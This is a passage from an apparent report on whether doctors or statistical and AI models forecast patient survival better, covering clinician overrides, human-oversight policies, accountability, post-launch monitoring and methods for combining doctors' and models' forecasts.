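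The result is limited in medicine because a correlation shows roughly how well a formula ranks people, and a formula with equal weights gives no probabilities until someone calibrates it. Dawes defended using correlation by arguing that most social decisions involve picking the best from a set, such as applicants for a fixed number of places. His argument applies to ranking patients for donor organs, but not to deciding whether to operate on a particular patient.

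Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. His medical example was a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors scored individual features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings barely correlated with how long they had lived. A regression that used the doctors' own scores for the individual features did predict survival. The comparison was a little unfair, since the doctors were rating severity and the regression was fitted to survival time. Still, the doctors had evidently noticed features that mattered but failed to make use of them in their overall ratings.

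Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave the problem a name in their 2021 book, *Noise*. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Two doctors may give one patient very different prognoses, and one doctor may give different prognoses on Monday morning and Friday night. A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. The book relies on a standard piece of statistics:

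average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Consider a large group of similar patients, 30% of whom will die within six months. Depending on the day, a doctor estimates their risk at 10%, 30% or 50%, each equally often. The average estimate is 30%, so the doctor has no bias, but the average squared error is (20² + 0² + 20²)/3, or about 267. A formula that always gives 40% has a bias of 10 points and no noise, so its average squared error is 100, which makes it more accurate than the doctor despite its bias. The formula's error is also easier to fix, because a hospital can subtract 10 points from every estimate.

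Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from formulas that imitate a particular judge. A researcher fits a formula to a psychologist's past predictions and uses it in place of the psychologist. The formula adds no information about the outcome, but it was more accurate than the person it imitated for 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists. The only published exception Dawes knew of involved 43 bank loan officers predicting which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and the formulas about 72%, but a reanalysis that rescaled the data reversed the result.

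Consistency is less of an advantage when the choice of model is partly arbitrary, as it was with the ovarian tumour models of Barreñada and colleagues. A hospital that adopts one model will treat similar patients alike, but another hospital with a different model may treat them differently, and staff at neither hospital will notice the difference.

### What follows for overrides

Holders of the actuarial view conclude that letting clinicians override the model freely loses most of its advantage. Overriding a yes-or-no prediction either corrects an error or introduces one, so overrides raise accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician picks. If the model is right for 80% of patients, the clinician has to find a group in which its error rate is above 50% rather than the usual 20%. A decisive fact like Meehl's broken leg meets that standard, but a vague feeling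 that the patient looks better than the prediction suggests usually won't.

The standard is hard to apply because a formula's mistakes are much easier to see than the mistakes it prevents. Dawes once saw a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, drop a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though, as far as he knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. The staff presumably made more errors than the formula, but nobody had listed them next to the formula's. Dawes suggested that clinicians write down their predictions and check them later, so that they would remember their failures as well as their successes.

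One objection is that very few of these studies concern survival. Death is a clearer outcome than grades or psychiatric diagnoses, and an intensive-care doctor who learns within days whether a patient lived gets better feedback than an admissions officer. Dawes had often heard that different experts or outcomes would have produced different results, and he replied that critics had failed to find such a case in 25 years. That is a fair reason to expect formulas to do well at predicting death too. But it doesn't show how large their advantage over doctors would be, and a small advantage would give hospitals little reason to restrict their doctors.

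Critics also object that the experts in many of the studies could use only the facts that went into the formula. Dawes limited his claim to such comparisons, in which the expert and the formula had the same codable information. A doctor at the bedside usually has information that the model lacks. Grove and Meehl thought that such extra information, together with chance, probably explained the few studies in which clinicians did better. But more information does not always help. In the 2000 meta-analysis, clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the people they were judging, probably because an interview leaves a vivid impression that does little to predict the outcome. A doctor who hears from a patient that he plans to stop dialysis, however, has learned a fact with a large, known effect on survival.

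The actuarial argument also concerns only predictions. Meehl's and Dawes's results are not evidence against a doctor who accepts the predicted risk but departs from the software's advice because of the patient's values. A hospital that counts such decisions as overrides will overestimate how often its doctors disagree with the model's predictions.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

The actuarial view applies to tested formulas, but some tools that hospitals use would fail testing. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Independent researchers found that it ranked patients poorly, gave inaccurate probabilities and could overwhelm staff with alerts, so doctors would have been mistaken to follow it faithfully.

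Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that the usual reassurance, that a clinician will catch the errors, can do harm. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that the policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although most of the evidence suggests that people do this badly.

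Green also argues that the rules shield the organisations that buy these tools. If officials have doubts about an algorithm, they can promise that a person will review every output. The promise satisfies the critics, so the algorithm goes into use with its faults uncorrected, and the reviewer then misses most of the errors. Green calls the result a "false sense of security" and says it lets vendors and agencies avoid answering for the harm.

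This can happen even when reviewers catch some errors. Suppose a hospital is considering a model that gives badly wrong predictions for 10% of patients. It would normally reject the model, but accepts it because doctors will check each prediction. If they catch three in ten of the errors, 7% of patients still get a badly wrong prediction. The hospital would have done better to wait for a model with a 5% error rate, even if nobody reviewed its predictions.

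Green's evidence comes from government, where the reviewer may be a judge or a caseworker with a file. Doctors may do better because they can examine the patient, though only experiments with clinicians can show whether they do. But doctors have very little time. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, whose work is the subject of The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), argues that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded hospitals, cannot give AI the careful attention that current rules rely on. While clinicians remain in the loop, he wants regulators and hospitals to give them clear, limited tasks, with training and support. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, similarly concludes that a nominal human in the loop is not enough if clinicians receive too many outputs to examine or cannot reliably detect errors.

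### Who takes the blame

When review fails, someone still has to answer for the result, and Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

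One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water to the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed and backup pumps started, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No gauge in the control room showed the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and turned off the pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

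Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. But managers had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging and still kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

In a hypothetical medical equivalent, a model gives a man a 4% risk of dying within a month, and his doctor sends him home. He dies a week later. The software had treated a missing blood test result as normal, and the doctor's screen did not show this. The doctor was free to override the model, so the hospital can truthfully say that a doctor made the decision.

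Elish's examples come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, and deal largely with how the press and the public assigned blame. The evidence from hospitals is thinner. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The interviewees largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, and the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest a gap in oversight, because the clinicians expect the institution to have checked the tool, while an institution that relies on "clinician oversight" expects them to have done so.

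Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this gap an "accountability vacuum". She writes that laws on the subject exist, but often nobody has clearly assigned the duties of validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system. She proposes allocating those duties for every stage of a tool's life, including the investigation of incidents and redress for patients. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that an AMA brief published in November 2026 similarly gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. Dividing up the duties would not help clinicians much if the hospital's share consisted only of telling them to be careful.

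### Checking the tool before and after launch

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human review it plans will work. The public would then review that justification democratically and decide whether to approve it. Hospitals don't put software to a public vote, but they can adopt the requirement that the organisation prove its case before the tool affects anyone.

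The first step with a survival-risk model is to ask what the hospital wants it for. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI in end-of-life care, discusses a model that uses the predicted risk of death to prompt referrals to palliative care. Its questions include whether risk of death is a good stand-in for needing palliative care. Some patients with a low risk are in great pain, and some with a high risk already have all the help they want. The checklist also includes questions about who acts on an alert and who is responsible for a false one.

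The hospital can then deploy the model silently. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes this as storing the model's predictions for current patients without showing them to anyone who makes decisions. Staff later compare the predictions with what happened. The comparison shows whether the model is accurate at that hospital, and the predictions cannot have changed anyone's treatment because no clinician saw them. The comparison does not show whether patients will benefit once clinicians see the predictions.

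That requires a trial, and trials are rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for studies of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The figures leave out prediction tools that hospitals use without clearance, so we cannot tell from them how many survival-risk models have had a proper trial.

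The hospital has to keep checking a model after launch, because it can become inaccurate without anyone altering it. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 200 patients a month, and about 60 of them die, as expected. Then a better treatment arrives and deaths fall to 40 a month. A doctor who sees ten of these patients would expect three deaths and might see two, which could easily be chance. A shortfall of 20 among 200 patients would very rarely happen by chance, so someone reviewing results for the whole hospital would notice that the predictions were now too high. Institutional oversight is clearly better than clinicians' review at catching this kind of error.

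Monitoring is also difficult. If the new treatment helps all patients about equally, their ranking stays the same and so does the AUC, so a hospital tracking only the AUC would miss the change. Yet the AUC was among the measures reported most often in the studies covered by *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, and few researchers explained their choice. Once clinicians act on the predictions, a fall in deaths among high-risk patients may also mean that the model is working as intended. The same review found 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and the only guideline gave little advice on statistics. Institutional monitoring is therefore a sensible but little-tested idea, which is close to what Green says about human oversight.

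### What hospitals do in practice

Some hospitals have built formal systems for overseeing AI tools. *Internal Accountability for AI in Medical Practice* is the Mayo Clinic's account of its own system, in which a central review board assesses AI tools, and staff align development and deployment with regulations and best practice. Another example is *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), which combines controlled experiments, clinician feedback and technical monitoring for an AI agent built into health records. According to that paper, working examples of this kind remain rare despite the theory. A survey reported in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) supports that impression. About a quarter of the US hospitals surveyed used AI imaging tools in 2022, with little thorough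 piloting or monitoring.

The gap in clinician oversight seems to be widest after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

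Yusuf Yesil's headline goes further than this finding. Monitoring may have taken place without being mentioned in the studies. The missing oversight was also of the tool itself, meaning a regular way for clinicians to report problems and have someone act on them. Doctors in those hospitals may well have kept seeing individual outputs and overriding some of them. And 12 studies are too few to show much about hospitals in general. They are still evidence against dropping clinicians' review now on the grounds that institutions will do the job better, because there is no sign in them that clinicians had any formal part in that job after launch.

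A hospital that has bought or built a model also has an interest in approving it, and a review board's approval could give people the same false reassurance as the promise of a human reviewer. Green proposes requiring approval from outside the agency. A hospital board made up of the people who chose the product would not meet that requirement.

### What a review board cannot see

The main reply in defense of clinicians is that they examine individual patients, so they can catch errors that an institution would miss in group data. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, the model may give a fairly healthy woman a predicted risk of 60%. A board may know that the model is well calibrated, but it would not notice this mistake in the monthly figures. A doctor who finds the woman dressed and doing the crossword has good reason to repeat the test.

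This reply correctly shows that someone at the bedside should look for facts the model lacks or has wrong, but most hospitals give their clinicians a broader job. It gives no reason to expect a clinician to notice that the model overestimates everyone's risk by a third, or underestimates it for one ethnic group, since those errors show up only across many patients. A hospital that wants protection from both kinds of error needs clinicians to check individual cases and a team to monitor the model's results across patients.

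The monitoring team also needs the clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a consensus of specialists, describes physicians as the frontline monitors of a tool after launch, because they see how it affects decisions and when staff start ignoring its alerts. Physicians' overrides are useful data but easy to misread. If they override 1% of predictions, the model may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking its predictions.

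A hospital can learn more by following up the patients whose predictions its doctors overrode. If the doctors were right in more than half of those cases, their overrides are making the yes-or-no predictions more accurate, and the hospital has an answer to the actuarial objection. If they were right in only a third, it has a reason to tighten the rules. The count needs some care because a doctor who overrides a prediction may also change the treatment, and therefore the outcome.

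## Who forecasts survival better: doctors, models or both together

Few of the comparisons that Meehl and Grove collected concerned death, but researchers have since compared doctors with survival-risk models directly. Models have mostly done better in cancer care and doctors have done better in intensive care, but the margin depends greatly on which model researchers use and how they ask doctors for a forecast.

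### How accurate doctors are

The best-known study is Christakis and Lamont's *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000). They telephoned doctors who had just referred a patient to one of five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long the patient would live. They collected forecasts from 343 doctors for 468 patients, half of whom died within 24 days. A forecast counted as accurate if the patient lived for between two-thirds and four-thirds of the predicted time. By that standard, 20% were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic.

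The average forecast was 5.3 times as long as the patient's actual survival. A few very early deaths can greatly raise this average, since a forecast of 60 days for a patient who dies after two is 30 times as long as the actual survival. According to a commentary on CancerNetwork, a percentage standard may also be misleading when survival is very short, because families may not see the difference between two days and four as serious. But even when Christakis and Lamont accepted any forecast between half and double the actual survival, only 34% of forecasts counted as accurate.

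In a commentary published with the study, the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes wrote that halving every forecast to correct for the doctors' optimism would have made the forecasts only marginally more accurate. The forecasts were widely scattered, and their correlation with actual survival was only 0.28. The most experienced quarter of doctors were the most accurate. Doctors who had known the patient for longer made more errors, and Christakis and Lamont thought this might be because those doctors were personally invested in the outcome.

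A later review of 42 studies, *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016), found similar problems but a wide range of results. When clinicians had to choose from a list of survival periods, they picked the right one between 23% and 78% of the time. The number of options does not explain the range, because two studies that offered only two options found accuracies of 78% and 32%, the latter worse than tossing a coin. No profession was consistently more accurate than another.

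*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (2022) covers 1,833 patients with incurable cancer. A doctor and a nurse jointly predicted whether each patient would live for days, weeks or months, and they were right 62% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted it for only 37% of the patients who died that soon. Families therefore have good reason to take such a warning seriously, but little reason to feel reassured if the doctor doesn't give one.

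Doctors predict survival better when they don't have to name a single length of time. In four of the studies that White and colleagues reviewed, clinicians gave the probability that a patient would survive to a certain date, and their AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.78. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2005), Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues asked oncologists for a worst case, a typical case and a best case for each of 102 patients with incurable cancer. The worst case was the time that 90% of similar patients would outlive. These estimates were well calibrated, and 10% of the patients died sooner than their worst case. So doctors are bad at predicting when a patient will die, but many can rank patients fairly well and give a realistic range.

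Doctors can also be too pessimistic. Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues (2022) found in *PREMIUMS* that staff in a Belgian intensive-care unit gave patients an average 15.1% risk of dying in the unit, while 8.5% died. The direction of the error may depend on what doctors are asked. A doctor might overestimate a patient's risk of dying this month, at 30%, and also overestimate how long the patient will live, at six months. Intensive-care patients also differ from hospice patients in many other ways, which may explain the difference. A hospital that wants to correct its doctors' forecasts should therefore first check which way they err.

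### Doctors against models

One of the largest comparisons of doctors and models was part of SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill patients in five American teaching hospitals. The study also tested what happens when doctors receive predictions. In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) built a model from age, diagnosis, 11 physiological measurements and a few other facts available on the third day of the study. Interviewers asked each patient's physician for a survival estimate on the same day.

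Two later studies concern cancer. In *Automated model versus treating physician for predicting survival time*, Gensheimer, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) asked radiation oncologists to estimate the life expectancy of patients whose cancer had spread. They compared these estimates with the predictions of a machine-learning model that used doctors' notes, laboratory results and vital signs. The other study, *Comparing Clinician Estimates versus a Statistical Tool for Predicting Risk of Death*, was done at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York in 2022. Researchers emailed clinicians on the afternoon after a patient's admission to ask for the probability of death within 45 days. Their model was a regression based mainly on routine blood tests.

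*Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 12 studies that compared physicians with scoring systems, and pooled the AUCs from seven of them.

| Study | Patients and outcome | Doctors' AUC | Model's AUC | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knaus and colleagues | 4,028 seriously ill inpatients, survival for 180 days | same as the model | 0.78 | 0.82 |
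| Gensheimer and colleagues | 685 patients with metastatic cancer, survival for one year | 0.72 | 0.77 | – |
| *Comparing Clinician Estimates versus a Statistical Tool for Predicting Risk of Death* | 911 cancer inpatients, death within 45 days | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sinuff and colleagues | intensive-care patients in seven studies, death in the unit or hospital | 0.85 | 0.63 | – |

At Memorial Sloan Kettering, the model's lead over the clinicians is too large to be due to chance. The model's lead in the 2020 study is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the doctors' AUC (0.63 to 0.81) contains the model's whole interval. In that study, the doctors had a slightly higher AUC than a simple model based only on how active the patient was.

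Many of the clinicians in the Memorial Sloan Kettering study were at a disadvantage because they had only just met the patient. Those who had known the patient for at least a week had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Chicago finding that doctors make more errors about patients they know well, because the two studies measured different things. A doctor may be good at telling which patients are sicker but still be wrong about how long they will live. Even the Memorial Sloan Kettering clinicians who knew their patients gave risk estimates that were far too high.

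Among patients with the same model-predicted risk, clinicians' risk estimates were also about 6 percentage points higher for African American patients than for white patients, and about 8 points higher for Asian American patients than for white patients. Some of this gap might reflect illness that blood tests do not detect, but it could also reflect prejudice. If so, a hospital that added clinicians' estimates to a model would add that prejudice to its predictions.

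*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger study in California, in which 74 oncology clinicians answered a simpler question: would they be surprised if a patient died within three months? The clinicians flagged about 30% of the patients who died, so the researchers set the model's cut-off to flag the same share. Of the patients the model flagged, 60% died within three months, compared with 35% of those the clinicians flagged. Of the patients flagged by both, 69% died, but they made up only one in eight of all the patients who died.

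The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians. A doctor may be unsurprised by a death that had only a 30% chance, so answering "not surprised" is not the same as predicting death. The model's advantage also came largely from patients who were very close to death. When Zachariah and colleagues left out visits in the last 36 days of life, patients flagged by the model were about as likely to die as those flagged by clinicians. The model was therefore no better at giving warnings a month or more ahead, which are more useful for planning care.

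### Why doctors did better in intensive care

The results from intensive care favour doctors by a wide margin, but Sinuff and colleagues searched for studies only up to 2005. Newer models rank patients much better than the scores they reviewed. The model that Uddin and colleagues tested on 205 hospitals had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.63 for the older scores. The patients were different, so this does not show that the newer model would match doctors at the bedside, but doctors' lead over the older scores is no longer good evidence that they beat the best available models.

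Intensive-care doctors can also make their own forecasts come true. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* links doctors' forecasts to the withdrawal of life support. Patients whom doctors gave less than a 10% chance of surviving were more likely to die than others who were similarly ill. The doctors may have noticed something that the severity scores missed, or some patients may have died because staff stopped treatment. If even a minority died because treatment stopped, the doctors' AUC overstates how well they predict survival.

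In a study of 303 intensive-care patients, described in the American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes*, physicians and nurses made more accurate forecasts when they were confident. Physicians were best at predicting whether a patient would be alive after six months and worst at predicting the patient's mental functioning. Many families care about both outcomes, but a survival-risk model predicts only survival.

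### Vendors' models and language models

A model that a hospital buys may be much less accurate than the models in these studies. The Epic End of Life Care Index estimates any adult patient's risk of death within a year, and hospitals that use Epic's record system can add it to a doctor's patient list. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) tested the index on outpatients with metastatic cancer at Stanford. Of the 1,283 patients whose outcome at one year was known, 23% had died. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.86 for cancer patients, but the index achieved only 0.73 in this test, compared with 0.82 for Stanford's own cancer model.

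Part of the gap comes from the data. Epic's index does not include the stage of the cancer, because records often don't store it in a form that software can read. Stanford's model draws on 4,279 variables, including phrases from doctors' notes. Its developers had also trained it on earlier Stanford patients, which gave it an advantage there, and another hospital could not count on the same accuracy. The index's 0.73 is close to the 0.72 that doctors achieved in the 2020 study of similar patients. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that an oncologist who deferred to the index might be no more accurate.

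Patients can now also ask a general-purpose language model how long they are likely to live. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) turned the records of patients with five types of cancer into short written descriptions and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to predict survival. They compared its predictions with those of random survival forests trained on the same kind of patients. For several cancers, the language model's average error in survival time was within 10% of the forests' error. For prostate cancer in one group of patients, its error was smaller, at 5.5 years compared with 6.6 for the forests.

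But GPT-5.6-Sol was worse at ranking patients for every type of cancer. In the same prostate cancer group, its C-index was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the forest. A forecaster can be good at estimating survival time but poor at ranking patients. For example, telling every patient the typical survival for their cancer would give many of them a reasonably close answer, but it would be useless for deciding whom to see first. The language model also tended to underestimate how many patients would survive for many years, which could frighten people who have a good chance of long survival. The study did not include doctors, so it doesn't show whether an oncologist would give patients a better answer.

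### When a weaker forecaster still helps

In both studies that tested a combination, adding the doctors' estimates to the model's gave better forecasts than the model alone, even at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where the doctors were clearly less accurate than the model. This can happen when doctors and the model make different errors, because those errors partly cancel out in the combined estimate.

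Suppose a model and a doctor each forecast how many weeks a patient will live, and neither is too optimistic or too pessimistic on average. The model's errors have a standard deviation of m, the doctor's have a standard deviation of d, and the correlation between them is r. A hospital takes a weighted average of the two forecasts, with a weight of w on the doctor's and 1 − w on the model's. The variance of the combined error is

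(1 − w)²m² + w²d² + 2w(1 − w)rmd

It is smallest when

w = (m² − rmd) / (m² + d² − 2rmd)

The bottom of this fraction is positive unless the two forecasters make identical errors, so w is positive only when m² is greater than rmd. This means that the doctor's forecast deserves a positive weight only if

r < m/d

For example, the model's errors might have a standard deviation (m) of 10 weeks and the doctor's (d) 15 weeks. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.4, the best weight on the doctor's forecast is 40/205, or about 0.2, and the standard deviation of the combined error is about 9.6 weeks, down from 10 for the model alone. If r is 0.7, it exceeds m/d, which is about 0.67, so the doctor's forecast should get no positive weight and the hospital does better to use the model alone.

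If a doctor took the model's forecast and moved it up or down at random, the doctor's errors would be the model's errors plus some noise, and the correlation between the two sets of errors would be exactly the limit, m/d. To deserve any weight, a doctor who is less accurate than the model must do better than random adjustment, either by using information that the model lacks or by making better use of the same information.

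The gain in this example is small and easily lost. If the hospital gave the two forecasts equal weight, the standard deviation would rise to about 10.5 weeks, which is worse than the model alone. To keep the gain, a doctor who adjusts the model's forecast by feel would have to give their own opinion only a fifth of the weight, and few people discount their own judgement that much. The gain is larger when the two forecasters are equally good. Then m/d is 1, and a simple average helps unless they always make the same errors. This fits the SUPPORT results, in which doctors and the model ranked patients equally well and the combination had a clearly higher AUC than either.

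Extra opinions add little when they are based on the same information. In *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026), several language-model agents reviewed and revised risk estimates for intensive-care patients. The revisions raised the average predicted risk by 8 percentage points in one set of patients and 5 in another, but did not clearly improve the ranking of patients by risk. Of the 761 revisions that moved a patient across the cut-off for predicting death, 757 changed the prediction from survival to death. The agents read the same records, so their errors were probably highly correlated.

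### Testing whether doctors know something extra

A hospital can test whether its doctors have useful information that a model lacks, even if the doctors cannot explain what it is. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) show in *Auditing for Human Expertise* why comparing the doctors' accuracy with the model's is not enough. Suppose that survival depends equally on blood results, which the model measures precisely, and on how much the patient is eating, which nobody records. The doctor notices both but judges each only as good or bad, and is inconsistent from day to day. The doctor may be much less accurate than the model overall but still know something about the patient's eating that the model cannot learn.

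In their test, the researchers pair patients whose recorded data are the same or nearly so. For each pair, they randomly choose whether to swap the doctor's two predictions, then calculate how accurate the resulting set of predictions would have been. They repeat this many times. If the doctor was using only the recorded data, the real predictions should be no more accurate than the swapped ones. If the real predictions beat almost all the swapped versions, the doctor must have been using something else.

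For example, take 20 pairs of patients in which the doctor expected one to die and the other to live, and exactly one died. Guessing would pick the right patient in about ten pairs. If the doctor is right in 17 or more, luck is a poor explanation, because guessing would do that well only about once in 800 attempts.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to people who came to an emergency department with bleeding in the gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a points score with nine inputs, estimates which of these patients need hospital care, and doctors decide whom to admit. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information the score lacked. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues then grouped 3,617 such patients by score. At most scores, the doctors'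 decisions still helped predict which patients would have an adverse event.

These studies looked at hospital admission and measured adverse events, which need not be deaths. Admission may also affect which problems staff later find and record, which could make doctors' judgement look better than it is. But the method would work just as well for predictions of survival. It is also the best available check on the broken-leg argument, because it tests whether doctors as a group know something the models don't, without relying on what doctors say they know.

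A positive result does not show which patients would benefit from a doctor's opinion. Matching on all nine inputs split 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups, most of them too small to analyse. Alur and colleagues therefore sorted patients into seven groups, each made up of patients whom a class of simple algorithms could not tell apart. A hospital could then ask for a doctor's opinion only in the groups where it improves the forecast. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) report in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that people can improve an algorithm's predictions for particular cases, which researchers can identify in advance, even when the algorithm is better on average. That supports letting doctors override some predictions but not all.

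### Who does the combining

In SUPPORT and at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the researchers combined doctors' and models' forecasts statistically. In most hospitals, a doctor looks at the model's output and combines it mentally with their own forecast, which usually gives worse results. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

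People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, presumably because people often overruled it when it was right. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and forecasting survival is much closer to those than to the creative tasks in which teams gained. Doctors are often less accurate than a good model at forecasting cancer patients' survival, so for these patients the results are evidence against showing doctors the prediction and leaving them to weigh it.

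Doctors who see a model's prediction can adjust their own estimates too little. *Evaluation of the Clinical Utility of the Bone Metastases Ensemble Trees* describes a small exercise in which ten cancer doctors estimated survival for patients whose cancer had spread to the bones, then saw a model's output and estimated again. Their average estimate fell from 7.9 months to 6.9, while the patients had lived for an average of 5.9. Seeing the output therefore removed about half of the doctors' average overestimate. A hospital could instead have collected their first estimates and used a formula to combine them with the model's output.

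If clinicians gave a prediction before seeing the model's, the hospital could therefore put their estimates into a formula like the ones in SUPPORT and at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and also learn how accurate its own doctors are. But this would take clinicians' time, and even for a short survey, those at Memorial Sloan Kettering replied to only 31% of the emails.

### Doctors' judgements inside the model

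A model may owe part of its accuracy to doctors, although comparing the two assumes that they are separate. When doctors suspect that a patient is getting worse, they order tests, prescribe drugs and call in specialists, all of which goes into the record. A model can learn that these actions tend to come before a death. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that such a model may seem to warn doctors of a danger when its predictions partly reflect what they already suspect.

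An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. An updated version hardly changed under a similar test, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 before the exclusion and 0.80 to 0.90 after it. Sepsis develops over hours, so the same test might give a different result for a model that predicts death within a year.

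Survival-risk models also appear to rely on clinicians' judgement. For each patient in the 2025 Stanford study, Gensheimer and colleagues listed the five variables that most shortened the survival their model predicted. For 406 of the 1,399 patients, one of the five was a billing code for advance care planning, which means that someone had already discussed future care with the patient. The five included a palliative care visit for 80 patients and morphine for 79. These variables are reasonable predictors, since patients who have had such care are often closer to death. But if the hospital wants the model to prompt conversations about the end of life, it gains little when the model rates a patient as high-risk because that conversation is already on record.

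Doctors' judgements recorded in the input data cannot explain all of the models' success. The Memorial Sloan Kettering model used blood tests, age, sex, body measurements and recent admissions, with no notes or treatment codes, and it still forecast survival more accurately than the clinicians. Admissions depend partly on doctors' decisions, but the model's inputs contain little information about what a doctor thinks of the patient's prognosis.

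A model that relies on doctors' earlier decisions may not keep its high AUC at a hospital where staff record less or call in palliative care later. Its accuracy could also fall at the original hospital if doctors began waiting for its warning before acting, because their actions would then come too late to inform its predictions. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a model on predictions made before any sign of clinical suspicion. For a model that prompts serious illness conversations, that would mean measuring accuracy among patients with no earlier palliative care or advance care planning in their records.

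## Why an accurate forecast can lead to the wrong treatment

Doctors' decisions affect both the inputs and the outcomes in a model's training data. If a hospital has always given a certain drug to patients with lung cancer, a survival-risk model trained on its records predicts how long those patients live with the drug. To judge the drug's effect, a doctor deciding whether to give it also needs to know how long patients would live without it, and even a highly accurate model may contain no information about that.

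In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) explain that such a forecast stays accurate only as long as doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before. Yet hospitals often adopt a model to change those decisions.

A prognosis can still be a good guide to who needs treatment. If a drug cuts everyone's risk of death by a quarter, it lowers a 40% risk by 10 percentage points and an 8% risk by 2. Treating high-risk patients first then makes sense, provided that the model predicts the risk without the drug and the drug does reduce risk by a similar proportion in everyone. But doctors sometimes withhold a burdensome or scarce treatment from patients with a poor prognosis because they expect it to be futile. They use some prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer in this way. A poor prognosis under the usual treatment does not show that the treatment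 is failing, because the patient might do even worse without it.

### A rule that treats the wrong patients

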